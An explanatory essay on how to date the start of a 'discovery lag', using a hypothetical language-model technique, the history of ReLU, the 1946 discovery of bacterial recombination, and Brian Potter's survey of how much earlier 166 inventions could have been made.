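# When Does a Discovery Lag Begin? Dating How Long a Research Technique Went Undiscovered

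## What a discovery lag is and three ways to date its start

A discovery lag is the time between the moment when people could have found a technique and the moment when somebody did find it. It is a subtraction:

discovery lag = discovery date − start date

The discovery date is the date of the first public written demonstration that the technique works. A result that stayed in a notebook has no date that outsiders can check, and a proposal that nobody has tried is not yet a demonstration. The date is usually printed on the first page of a paper. It can only be revised to an earlier date. If someone finds a forgotten paper that demonstrated the technique earlier, the lag becomes shorter.

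The start of a lag is harder to date. No paper records when it became possible to find a given technique, so anyone computing a lag has to choose a starting event and defend the choice. The three usual candidates are when the last component came into existence, when the people who might have tried the technique had something to try it on, and when somebody stated the problem. These events can be many years apart.

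### Language models, and an invented technique

The example that follows requires a few definitions. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Running it repeatedly, and adding a chosen piece to the text each time, produces whole answers and essays. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Training sets these weights. The program predicts the next piece across an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

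The two main ways to change a finished model's behavior are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes the input text, by adding an instruction or a few worked examples or by rephrasing the question. It leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who can type to the model can try it in an afternoon. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It requires computing power, and either a copy of the weights or a company that holds them and sells fine-tuning as a service. So "had access to a suitable model" can be a more demanding condition for a fine-tuning technique than for a prompting technique, with a later date.

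The rewording check is a hypothetical technique in which a researcher asks a language model the same question in two different wordings and scores how close the answers are in meaning. If the answers disagree, she treats them as guesses. In this example, a 2023 paper shows that the check works, so the discovery date is 2023.

The earliest-possible date is when the last component of a technique (an idea, formula, method or part) first existed anywhere. Rewording a question is as old as examinations, so the last component in the example is the formula for scoring closeness of meaning. If that formula appeared in 2013, the lag is 10 years. This definition is generous, because the components may lie in different fields and may never have been seen together.

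The earliest-enabled date is the date by which people who might have tried the technique had access to a model, material or instrument on which it would visibly work. Suppose that the first model whose answers were good enough for agreement between them to be informative reached outside researchers in 2019. Somebody who tried the check on a weaker model in 2016 would have compared nonsensical answers and moved on. The lag is 4 years when counted from 2019.

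The problem-framing date is the date by which someone had publicly stated the problem clearly enough for others to look for a solution. A 2021 paper states that users cannot tell a model's guesses from its knowledge, and calls for a warning sign that takes little compute. Measured from that paper, the lag is 2 years.

A critic who wants the field to look slow will quote ten years and a defender will quote two, and both have subtracted correctly.

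The order of the three dates in this story is an accident of the story. The problem may be much older than any means of solving it, or the last missing piece may be a formula that turns up after the model and the problem are already there:

| Version of the example | Components complete | Suitable model | Problem framed | Lags to 2023, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | 2013 | 2019 | 2021 | 10, 4 and 2 years |
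| An old problem | 2013 | 2019 | 2001 | 10, 4 and 22 years |
| A late formula | 2022 | 2019 | 2021 | 1, 4 and 2 years |

In each row, the latest date (2021, 2019 and 2022, respectively) is when all the conditions first held together. If P, E and F are the three dates and D is the discovery date, the lag from that latest date is D − max(P, E, F), which is always the shortest of the three lags. If every condition was a gating condition, meaning that nobody could have found the technique or shown that it worked without it, then the discovery was possible only during this shortest lag.

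Of the three conditions, the problem statement is the most open to doubt as a requirement for discovery. A demonstration needs its parts and something to demonstrate on, so the first two dates cannot fall after the discovery, at least for the discoverer. But people sometimes find a technique by accident, or while working on something else, before anyone has stated the problem it solves. The lag from problem framing is then negative, and the lack of a stated problem cannot have delayed the discovery.

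Rounding also matters when lags are short. A two-year lag from 2021 to 2023 could mean thirteen months (December 2021 to January 2023) or thirty-five (January 2021 to December 2023). For a lag of forty years, the difference would be unimportant. Measuring in calendar years also gives a year in which three people worked near the problem the same weight as one in which three thousand did. An effort-adjusted lag, counted in researcher-years, would correct for this.

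### Why people measure it

People usually cite a long lag as a sign that a field overlooked something easy to try. If the parts were available for ten years and the finished technique takes an afternoon to try, perhaps too few people were looking, and perhaps other easy techniques are still undiscovered. This is a claim of neglect, meaning that the delay came from too few people looking rather than from difficulty, missing means or chance. The cause matters in practice because a funder can pay more people to look but cannot do much about chance.

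The economist Alex Tabarrok named this pattern in a 2010 Marginal Revolution post, *Ideas Behind Their Time*. Some ideas are ahead of their time, such as Babbage's analytical engine, and others occur to several people at once, such as calculus or the telephone. Tabarrok added ideas behind their time, those that "could have been discovered much earlier but which were not." His examples include experimental economics, which he thinks Adam Smith could have invented, and randomised clinical trials, which he can imagine Aristotle or one of his students proposing. He suggests that one reason such ideas stay hidden is that they face an objection other ideas escape: if this is so great, why has nobody done it before?

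The length of a lag under that definition depends on what "could have" means, and Tabarrok does not say which start date he means. Aristotle's Athens knew how to assign people by lot, because it chose officials that way. But a trial also needs a way to judge whether the difference between two groups is larger than luck would produce, and the mathematics of chance dates from the seventeenth century. Without it, a trial could have revealed large effects but would have struggled to reveal small ones. So the lag for randomised trials is either more than two thousand years or a few hundred, depending on whether the mathematics counts as a component. An addendum to the post points to Jason Crawford's question of why it took so long to invent various things, which also needs a starting point before anyone can answer it.

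Writers on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have made similar observations about their own field. In 2023 Chris Leong listed recent advances in alignment that had come from keeping things simple. One was a lie detector that asks a language model some follow-up questions and feeds the answers to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Another used a network with a single hidden layer to separate the tangled concepts inside a model. Leong recalled that when he first became interested in alignment, there was a belief in the field that progress took genius. His list was evidence against that belief, and he thought the field might be at a stage where many advances were still easy to find.

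He did not compute any lags, and two of his remarks would shorten them. He noted that several of the methods depend on models being powerful and steerable, directly in some cases and arguably indirectly in others, which makes the earliest-enabled date later. He also wrote that the method that had impressed him most, a way to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true, was not unthinkable "if you ask the right questions". That sounds like a late problem-framing date, which would mean the method had not been available for long, even if it is simple.

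Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, used the idea in 2022 to support that view. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that actually work. With that book, people could perhaps build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without it, they will have to use whatever complicated and fragile methods they know, and he expects the first serious attempt to be the only one. Science finds its simple ideas by retrying for decades, he argued, and this time there won't be decades to retry. He gave machine-learning readers ReLU as an example of a simple idea that came late.

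### ReLU, and the difference between finding and adopting

Neural networks, which include today's language models, consist of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum x through an activation function. For decades the usual choice was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, or the closely related hyperbolic tangent. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(x, 0), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

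The difference affects training. The standard method, back-propagation, calculates how to change each weight by passing an error signal backwards through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so, ignoring the weights, ten layers shrink the signal to at most (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, about one millionth of its original size, and the early layers learn almost nothing. ReLU's slope is 1 wherever the unit is active, so it doesn't shrink the signal there.

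Yudkowsky's summary was that the idea of ReLU "wasn't discovered, validated, and popularized until decades later". Those three events have different dates.

The function itself is old. Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, simulated a layered network on a digital computer, basing its design on the visual systems of the cat and the monkey. Its units broke a picture down into dots, line segments of a given orientation and the ends of lines, as a first step towards machine reading of handwriting. Many later accounts identify these units with ReLU. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also credits Fukushima with introducing it, though in a passage about his better-known network of 1980, and some histories trace it further back, to Alston Householder's 1941 mathematical model of nerve fibres. Neuroscientists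 kept using the function. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) finds it in their literature no later than 1995, and points out that a 2000 paper used it without a reference, as is usual for something readers already know.

Machine learning researchers took up the rectified linear unit (ReLU) around 2010. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, credited Kevin Jarrett and colleagues with showing a year earlier that rectification improved image-recognition networks. In their own comparison on cluttered pictures of toys, networks with two hidden layers and no preliminary training misclassified 17.6% of the test images with rectified units, against 23.6% with the binary units then usual in that kind of network. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent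 on four collections of images. Since 2006 researchers had been getting deep networks to learn by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data. Without this preliminary training, ReLU had the lower error rate on all four collections. The gap was largest on a set of distorted handwritten characters, where ReLU's error rate was 32.64% against 36.46%. With preliminary training, ReLU's error rate on that set was 32.86%, so the extra step was no longer worth doing.

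The discovery lag of ReLU depends on how the technique is defined. If it is "use max(x, 0) in a layered network that picks out visual features", the lag ended when Fukushima demonstrated it in 1969, and the 41 years from then to 2010 are a delay in adoption. If it is "train deep networks with max(x, 0) because they learn better that way", the discovery date is 2009 or shortly after. Back-propagation is a component of this second technique and became widely known in 1986, so the lag from the earliest possible date is 23 years. Even that may be too long, since sigmoids may well do better in very small networks, and the networks of the 1980s were very small. The lag would then start when networks grew large enough for the advantage to show. That year is hard to fix, and each year it falls after 1986 shortens the lag by one.

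Some neglect probably remains after all these deductions. In the early 2000s researchers avoided ReLU partly because its graph has a corner at zero, where the slope is undefined, and they believed that training required smooth functions. Glorot and colleagues tested this belief by also running a smoothed version, which did worse on all four collections without preliminary training. The experiment took few resources. ReLU had existed in neuroscience for decades, and Yoshua Bengio recalled in an interview reprinted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* that the group tried it because one of his students had been working with neuroscientists.

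Measuring a lag to the date a technique was widely adopted, instead of the date it first appeared, always lengthens the lag, but people are drawn to adoption dates because they are easy to notice. If the rewording check appears in 2023 and most laboratories adopt it in 2026, measuring to 2026 turns lags of 10, 4 and 2 years into 13, 7 and 5. The three added years reflect how research spreads, which may have nothing to do with how hard anyone looked. Tabarrok's examples have the same problem. He says himself that Vernon Smith, who made experimental economics take off in the 1960s, was not the first experimental economist, and that the "bullet time" effect of *The Matrix* had precedents.

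Citations can mislead even about which paper came first. Agarap's *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (2018) tested the function only in a network's last layer, which assigns the label. So many later papers cited it as the origin of ReLU that Agarap revised it in April 2026 to correct the record, citing Nair and Hinton for the function's introduction to deep learning and much older biological models for its origins. Relying on the mistaken citations would date the discovery 49 years after Fukushima's simulation.

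## Sex in bacteria: feasible in 1908, found in 1946

In 1946 Edward Tatum, a biochemist at Yale, and Joshua Lederberg, a medical student on leave from Columbia, showed that bacteria can exchange genes. Textbooks at the time taught that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two, which gives both daughter cells the parent's genes, apart from the occasional mutation. Sexual reproduction brings genes from two parents together in new combinations, a process called recombination. Geneticists studied heredity by crossing parents and counting the combinations among the offspring. If they could cross bacteria, they could study them the same way they studied peas and flies.

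Lederberg later wondered why nobody had done it decades earlier, and he spent years on the question with Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist of science.

### How the experiment worked

The main obstacle was that recombination might be very rare. A bacterium with genes from two parents looks like any other under a microscope, and nobody can inspect a million cells one by one. Lederberg and Tatum (1946), in *Gene Recombination in Escherichia coli*, solved this by starving the cells that had not recombined.

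Normal *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can live on a minimal medium of sugar and salts because it makes its own vitamins and amino acids. X-rays or ultraviolet light can break one of the genes involved, and the mutant then grows only when given the substance it can no longer make. Lederberg and Tatum used two strains with three such defects each. One needed threonine, leucine and thiamin, and the other needed biotin, phenylalanine and cystine.

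They grew the two strains together in a rich broth, washed the cells with sterile water, and spread them thickly on plates of minimal medium, where neither parent can grow. A cell that combines the working genes of both parents needs no supplements, so it multiplies into a colony visible to the naked eye. About one cell in a million was a recombinant.

A colony could also have appeared because a broken gene had mutated back. This had already spoiled Lederberg's 1945 experiment on the mould *Neurospora*, as Lederberg (1986) recalled in *A fortieth anniversary reminiscence*. Using strains with at least two defects made this much less likely, because a false result then required two rare mutations in the same cell. If each mutation occurs once in ten million cells, both occur in one cell in a hundred trillion. When Lederberg and Tatum grew each strain alone, the only new types they found had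 lost one defect and still needed the other two substances.

In some experiments they also made one parent resistant to a virus that kills bacteria. Resistance gave a cell no advantage on the plates, yet some of the self-sufficient colonies were resistant and others were not, as expected if the genes had been shuffled. When they presented the work in July 1946, the French microbiologist André Lwoff objected that the two strains might just be feeding each other. Lederberg later isolated single cells under the microscope, which satisfied Lwoff's group.

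A cross took one night. It took about six weeks from the first serious attempts to reach well-controlled positive results.

### What makes a discovery postmature

Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, proposed the term "postmature" for discoveries that seem to have come late. It mirrors "premature", which describes discoveries that scientists fail to take up when they are made. The usual example of a premature discovery is Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which biologists ignored for thirty-five years.

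A discovery counts as postmature only if, in retrospect, scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, understood it in the terms they were using, and appreciated what it implied. The last two conditions account for how people would have received the discovery, which a start date alone leaves out. If someone had crossed bacteria in a year when nobody could see the point, the result would have been another premature discovery, so its absence from that year is no great loss.

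Some postmature discoveries answer questions that people knew about and put aside. The chemist Linus Pauling said there was "no reason why" he could not have found the alpha helix, a coil into which many protein chains fold, eleven years earlier with a few hours' work. According to *From Schizomycetes to Bacterial Sexuality*, a longer unpublished draft of Lederberg and Zuckerman's study, Pauling spent part of the summer of 1937 trying to interpret X-ray photographs of keratin, the protein in hair, without success. With no great pressure to explain them, he moved on to problems he found more engaging.

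By Pauling's account, he already had both the problem and the knowledge he needed, so the lag is eleven years whichever start date is used. The case also shows that neglect can be reasonable, since whether he was wrong to leave the problem depends on what he achieved in the meantime. The "few hours" figure is somewhat suspect too, because it is how long the work takes someone who already knows which idea will succeed.

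Zuckerman and Lederberg acknowledged this weakness. Historians can observe prematurity because the ignored paper exists, but postmaturity is "a matter of retrospective conjecture". The pair also expected to be accused of Whig history, which presents the past as steady progress towards the present. They argued that late discoveries are evidence that knowledge grows unevenly, so studying them should make people less inclined to believe in steady progress.

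That is a fair defence of their view of progress, but it does not help choose a start date. Someone still has to search old journals for the first sign of the method, and only a person who knows the answer can recognise it. Lederberg was also judging his own discovery, which is one reason the two of them checked his memories against letters and notebooks.

### Thirty-eight years, five years or two

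The earliest date that Zuckerman and Lederberg give for technical feasibility is 1908, when Carl Browning published experiments on drug-resistant trypanosomes, single-celled parasites of the blood. Drug resistance can be used to detect recombination, just as nutritional defects can. If one strain survives only drug A and the other survives only drug B, only a recombinant survives both. Browning injected mixtures of two resistant strains and found no recombination, reporting that the strains behaved "as if they were distinct species".

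Counting from Browning's 1908 paper to 1946 gives a lag of 38 years. This start date resembles the earliest-possible date, when the last component first existed somewhere. Lederberg did not know of the paper until Browning pointed it out to him in 1950. In his reply, Lederberg (1950) called it clearly the earliest anticipation of selective methods that he knew of, and asked whether Browning had designed the experiment to test for recombination. So even Browning may not have had the later idea in mind in 1908.

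There are other reasons to doubt 1908. Trypanosomes are not bacteria. Biologists later found that at least one species exchanges genes, but most likely inside the tsetse fly that carries it, where injecting animals would not reveal it. Selecting bacteria by drug resistance also requires several drugs that kill bacteria. Lederberg (1987), in *Genetic Recombination in Bacteria*, wrote that he might have used this method in 1945 if a broader range of antibiotics had been available. Bacteriologists in 1908 had fewer still. They could have marked strains by what they fermented or fed on, which some microbiologists already knew how to do, so the experiment was feasible in principle, though much harder than the one in 1946.

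The second candidate is 1941, when George Beadle and Tatum reported *Neurospora* mutants that each lacked the ability to make a particular nutrient. This gives a lag of 5 years and resembles the earliest-enabled date, because a cross between mutants of this kind could be detected. But *Neurospora* is a mould, and Tatum published *E. coli* strains with double defects only in 1945. Lederberg, who had started making his own, wrote to ask for them that September. The lag is one year if counted from those strains.

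The third possible starting date is 1944, which gives a lag of 2 years. That year, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty identified DNA as the substance that turns harmless pneumococci, the bacteria that cause pneumonia, into virulent ones. The change was hereditary, so a gene seemed to have passed from one bacterium to another, and it became important to know whether bacteria had genes like other organisms. This date is the closest to when the problem was framed, though Avery's group was studying the chemistry of the change and not bacterial sex. The bacteriologist James Sherman and his colleague Wing had explicitly framed the problem of bacterial sex in 1937, in a paper on attempts to reveal it.

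| Starting event | Year | Lag to 1946 | Start date it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browning mixes drug-resistant parasites | 1908 | 38 years | Earliest possible |
| Sherman and Wing look for sex in bacteria | 1937 | 9 years | Problem framing, read strictly |
| Beadle and Tatum make *Neurospora* mutants | 1941 | 5 years | Earliest enabled, read loosely |
| Avery's group identifies DNA | 1944 | 2 years | Problem framing, read loosely |
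| Tatum publishes double mutants of *E. coli* | 1945 | 1 year | Earliest enabled, read strictly |

Lederberg and Zuckerman, who studied this case most closely, did not settle on one start date. They suggest in one part of their draft that equally decisive experiments were possible "say in 1906", but elsewhere they put the delay at some 45 years, which means a start around 1901.

### Why so few people asked

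For much of the nineteenth century, many biologists believed that bacteria of different shapes were one organism changing form. In 1872 the German botanist Ferdinand Cohn concluded that the shapes were fixed. Three years later he classed all bacteria as Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", a name that implies they reproduce only by splitting. In 1881 Robert Koch introduced a simple way to grow pure cultures, and bacteriologists came to attribute reports of changing bacteria to contamination. Cohn's classification and Koch's method became known as the Cohn–Koch dogma.

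The doctrine was useful, because researchers have to keep bacterial species apart to show that a particular one causes a particular disease. It also made variation a disreputable subject. Anyone who mixed two strains and reported a third would have seemed to be admitting that their culture was contaminated.

Meanwhile bacteriologists worked mainly on disease, and geneticists worked on larger organisms whose offspring they could easily see. Lederberg and Zuckerman described this gap as one between applied and fundamental research. They had earlier attributed it to a lack of interest among doctors, who they assumed ran bacteriology. They dropped that assumption after looking up American authors in two leading journals for 1925 and finding that fewer than a quarter of those in one and only half of those in the other held medical degrees.

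The label influenced even Martinus Beijerinck, who led a group of microbiologists in Delft. He doubted that bacteria were fixed in form, knew the new work on plant hybrids, and used cultures in which only the microbes he wanted would thrive. Hardly anyone in the 1900s was better prepared to cross bacteria. But he accepted that they reproduced only by fission and never looked for signs of mating.

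Biologists could have asked whether bacteria have sex by 1910. Mendel's laws had been back in circulation since 1900, and sexual reproduction had been seen in fungi and other microbes. Biologists needed no further discovery to ask the question, but they had stopped examining a definition that stood in the way. To that extent, the delay in asking was part of the neglect. Starting the clock in 1944 leaves out that delay and gives a lag of only 2 years. It treats the missing question like a missing instrument, as something that excuses everyone who came before. Patent law faces a similar difficulty when an inventor's main contribution was to notice the problem.

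One argument for dating the lag from later than 1908 is that the discovery would have mattered less to biologists in 1910. Many thought bacteria too primitive to have genes, and a cross between them might have looked like a curiosity. Zuckerman and Lederberg are most confident that geneticists in the 1930s would have understood and appreciated the discovery. They say only "possibly" of bacteriologists in that decade, and they think Beijerinck's school "might" have seen the significance earlier. If a discovery has to pass all three tests at once, the delay that clearly counts as postmature began in the 1930s and lasted between seven and sixteen years.

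For part of that time, Sherman was asking at Cornell whether bacteria have sex. One of his students recalled in a letter to Lederberg that he brought up the subject almost daily and kept urging his students to work on it. They tried some of his ideas without much conviction. Searches by Sherman and Wing in 1937 and by other researchers in 1942 found nothing. Neither team had a way to kill off the parent cells, so they would have missed recombinants rarer than about one in a thousand, and the true rate was about one in a million. The delay after 1937 was therefore due in good part to the lack of such a method, although a version of it had been published in 1908 in a paper about parasites.

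### One strain in twenty

The 1946 experiment could easily have failed. Lederberg reports that only about one in twenty randomly chosen strains of *E. coli* would have given a positive result with the methods he and Tatum used. Their strain, K-12, was one of them. Tatum had taken it from Stanford's routine culture collection as a source of an enzyme for a different project.

If each strain has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in n randomly chosen strains is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>. A researcher would have to test fourteen strains for a 51% chance of success and forty-five for a 90% chance. The first success comes, on average, at the twentieth strain. Each strain also needs its own set of mutants, which were slow to make in 1945. A laboratory that tested two strains a year would therefore take ten years on average to succeed, even with a sound method and no neglect.

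The calculation assumes that researchers choose their strains independently, but they usually don't. In the 1940s, biologists who studied bacterial viruses agreed to work on a single strain, called B, so that they could compare results. Strain B would never have shown recombination with these methods, so twenty laboratories using it would all have failed, and their failures would have looked like strong evidence that bacteria have no sex.

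Chance cannot explain the years when nobody looked for recombination, but the poor odds of success may have discouraged people from trying. A failed search would not have shown that recombination was absent, and it would have been hard to publish. Zuckerman and Lederberg point out that both Lederberg and Tatum could risk failure. Lederberg was studying for a medical degree and did not need a thesis, and Tatum had other projects under way.

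Lederberg and Zuckerman wrote in their draft that recombination in *E. coli* might quite possibly have still been undiscovered when they were writing. By 1987 Lederberg was more optimistic. He found it hard to imagine that nobody would have found mating in some bacterium by the 1950s or 1960s, since far more people would have been working in the area and infectious drug resistance was becoming a medical problem. If Tatum had picked a different culture from the Stanford collection and the discovery had come in 1960, the lags from 1908, 1941 and 1944 would have been 52, 19 and 16 years instead of 38, 5 and 2, even though researchers before 1946 would have been no more or less curious.

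## How far back 166 inventions could have been made

Lederberg and Zuckerman studied bacterial recombination because its discovery seemed to have come late, and a case chosen for that reason cannot show how common long lags are. In May 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, asked how much earlier each of 166 inventions could have been made. The excerpt of his essay reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily begins with the maser, a microwave amplifier and the forerunner of the laser. The historian Joan Bromberg had noted that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

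The list came from Potter's earlier study *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, for which he selected the roughly 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. The timeline includes only inventions whose effect on history was "profound, global, and enduring".

### A skilled team with five years

Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, how much earlier a skilled team could have built each invention, given five years and the knowledge of the period. He got two dates for 166 of the 190 inventions. The "earliest plausible" date is when such a team might have succeeded, and the "earliest straightforward" date is when the work should have gone smoothly.

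The team knows only what people of its time knew, so it cannot rely on a discovery that nobody had made. A missing part, however, makes the date later only if the team could not make it within its five years.

Potter checked the answers for a sample of 20 inventions and found that about 97% of the verifiable claims were correct. That is a good rate for individual claims, such as when a chemist first described a compound, but a date can depend on several of them. If it depends on ten and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%. Some errors, though not all, would change the date.

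A harder problem is that the date itself cannot be verified, because it is a judgement about a team that never existed. Checking the claims in an answer also cannot reveal what the answer left out. If the model omits a machine's need for a good electrical insulator, the date will be wrong even if every sentence it wrote is true. Such omissions all make the invention look possible sooner than it was.

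Potter posted the full prompt and the output for each invention on GitHub, as Tabarrok noted on Marginal Revolution. A specialist who thinks the model overlooked something can therefore at least look for the omission in its output.

### The results under each date

| Gap between the start date and the invention | Earliest plausible | Earliest straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 107 inventions (64%) | 150 inventions (90%) |
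| More than 50 years | 59 inventions (36%) | 16 inventions (10%) |

Forty-three inventions, about a quarter of the 166, had a gap of more than 50 years measured from the plausible date but not from the straightforward one. Whether they count as late depends on how capable the imaginary team is. Thirty inventions had an average gap of more than 100 years. The average doesn't show how far apart an invention's two gaps are, since gaps of 190 and 10 years have the same average as gaps of 110 and 90.

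Tabarrok found the results reassuring. He concluded that most of the inventions could not have been made much earlier, and that useful technologies tend to appear quite quickly once they are possible. The straightforward dates support his conclusion, but by the plausible dates, more than a third of the inventions appeared over 50 years after they became possible, a delay longer than most inventors' careers.

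He picked out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and the Jacquard loom and canning as less so. The delay in anaesthesia is the hardest of these to excuse, because surgeons already knew that their patients were in pain. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and the dentist William Morton demonstrated it in surgery in 1846, a lag of about 300 years. The lag is still 46 years if counted from 1800, when Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in operations.

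Potter found shorter lags after 1900. More people were inventing by then, which would shorten the lags, but part of the change may come from later inventions using more recent parts. For example, any invention on the list that needed the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907 has a lag of at most 63 years, because the list stops in 1970. Newer parts would shorten the lags even if inventors had become no quicker to notice what was possible.

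The list also favours short gaps because it leaves out obscure inventions. In his earlier study, Potter found that 105 of the 190 inventions had more than one plausible effort behind them, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. He suspected that these rates were high because important problems attract many people. For example, there were more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. An obscure technique that only three people might have tried would have taken longer to appear, and it would not be on Wikipedia's timeline. The timeline also omits anything that has been possible for centuries but that nobody has invented yet.

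### How Potter's dates compare with the usual three

The plausible date is closest to the earliest-possible date. It can fall earlier, because the team may build a missing component itself, or later, because the components may exist but be too poor to work together. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a transistor-like device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs sought a patent on the transistor. According to Potter's earlier study, 1920s materials would almost certainly have made a working device impossible.

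The straightforward date resembles the earliest-enabled date, since both require materials and instruments good enough for the invention or technique to work. But the earliest-enabled date depends on what real people could obtain, while the straightforward date assumes Potter's imaginary team, which can use anything known in its period and has five years free to work on one project.

Neither of Potter's dates depends on anyone having stated the problem, because the team in his question already knows what to build. Someone in 1850 who had the skill and materials but no reason to think of the invention counts as having been able to make it.

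The Fleming valve of 1904 shows how much these differences matter. It was a glass bulb with the air pumped out, containing a hot filament and a separate metal plate. The filament gives off electrons, which cross to the plate when the plate is positively charged. The cold plate gives off almost none, so current flows only one way. John Ambrose Fleming used the valve to detect radio signals, which make the current in an aerial reverse so fast that the two directions cancel out in a meter. If only one direction gets through, the pulses add up and the meter moves.

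The parts existed by 1880, when Thomas Edison was making light bulbs with filaments and good vacuums, which gives a lag of 24 years. But a team in 1880 would not have known that a current could cross the vacuum. Edison reported this "Edison effect" in 1883, after putting an extra electrode inside a lamp, and counting from then gives a lag of 21 years. If the rule against new science is strict, 1883 is the earliest start. Yet Edison found the effect while trying to improve his lamps, and a skilled team with five years from 1880 might have stumbled on it too, so it is unclear whether the rule excludes an 1880 start.

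Heinrich Hertz first produced and detected radio waves in 1887, so before then there was no radio signal to try the valve on. The lag from 1887 is 17 years. In the late 1890s Guglielmo Marconi and others began selling wireless telegraphy, and poor detectors became a commercial problem. Counted from then, the lag is five to seven years.

Fleming had studied the Edison effect well over a decade before 1904. He thought of using it to detect radio waves only after he became an adviser to Marconi's company and needed a better detector. The 21-year lag is a fair measure of how long it had been possible to build the device, but hardly anyone wanted one for much of that time.

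The Wright Flyer had the opposite history. People had wanted to fly for centuries, and George Cayley described the principles of a fixed-wing aircraft in 1809, which gives a lag of 94 years to the first powered flights in 1903. They lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight. Tabarrok dates such engines to about 1880 and puts the earliest feasible flight in the late 1880s, so the Wrights were roughly 15 years behind. During those years several well-funded or determined people tried and failed, which suggests that the delay came from difficulty rather than neglect. Still, the lack of an engine explains only the delay in powered flight. The Wrights also spent years learning to control gliders, which required no engine.

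People could have made surgical masks many centuries before they knew of the problem that masks solve. Roman craftsmen could have made one from gauze and string in an afternoon, but they would not have known why a surgeon should wear it. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method, based on the theory that germs cause infection, in 1867. In 1897 the bacteriologist Carl Flügge showed that people spray bacteria in droplets when they talk, and Johann Mikulicz, a surgeon in the same city, described operating in a mask that year.

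The lag is therefore about two thousand years counting from when the materials became available, 30 years from Lister, and less than a year from Flügge. The Romans also could not have tested a mask, because nobody had a simple way to count the bacteria it stopped until Koch introduced his culture methods in 1881. If "surgical mask" means a cloth over the face, two thousand years is correct, but it does not measure neglect, because surgeons could have shortened only the 30 years after Lister.

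### Crawford's two gates

Jason Crawford, who runs the blog The Roots of Progress, avoids figures like the two thousand years by starting the count later. Crawford (2022) argued that the wait for an invention begins only once it is technically possible and has a market. Technical possibility covers the science, components, materials and manufacturing methods. A market exists when someone can make the invention at a price that others will pay. A crude version that shows the principle does not count, because an invention has to be practical.

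Crawford expects a wait even after both gates are open, because people have to get the idea, find money and free themselves from other projects. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, he says it is unsurprising for a commercial product to come a decade or more after its enabling technology, or two or three decades after a scientific discovery. By that measure the Fleming valve did not take surprisingly long, even counted from 1883. For the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries he would allow several decades. The newsletter version of his 2022 essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, lists the gap of more than 50 years between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's as normal.

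Crawford says that anyone who claims an invention could have come much sooner has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and show that none of them held it back. A general resemblance to an earlier device is not enough. For example, the steam-driven spinning ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century does not show that Rome could have had steam power, though people sometimes conclude that it does. Crawford cites an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque than Hero's ball.

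Crawford uses the computer as his model for proving that a gate was real. Demand was strong, especially in wartime, and several teams had built slower machines that worked, including the Harvard Mark I, which used electromechanical relays. ENIAC, completed in 1945 with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the tube amplifier of 1907.

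Counting from 1907 gives a lag of 38 years, though he thinks the computer may have had to wait for a more reliable tube from some later date. The amplifier was a Fleming valve with a third electrode. If the valve came up to 21 years late, the computer inherited some of that delay, which a count from 1907 leaves out. Potter's rule on missing parts can detect this kind of inherited delay, at least if the part could have been made within five years.

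### Flag signals and the telescope

Naval flag signals were one of the cases that puzzled Crawford. Flags are simple, and sending detailed orders to distant ships gives an admiral an obvious advantage, yet navies did not use elaborate flag codes until the eighteenth century. After reading an essay by the economic historian Anton Howes, Crawford concluded that sailors needed telescopes to make out flags at a distance, which "starts the clock much later."

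Howes did not think that telescopes explained the delay. In *The Beacons are Lit! Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?*, he points out that the telescope dates from 1608, but that English fleets in the 1670s used signal flags mostly to call captains aboard the admiral's ship for orders. French officers began to develop a more flexible system only in the 1740s. It worked on much the same principle as a torch code that the Greek historian Polybius described in the second century BC, which used two numbers to pick out a row and a column in a table of letters.

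The lag is about 1,900 years if counted from Polybius and more than 130 if counted from the telescope. If the telescope was a prerequisite, most of the lag disappears, but European navies were growing quickly and fighting often during the 130 years that remain.

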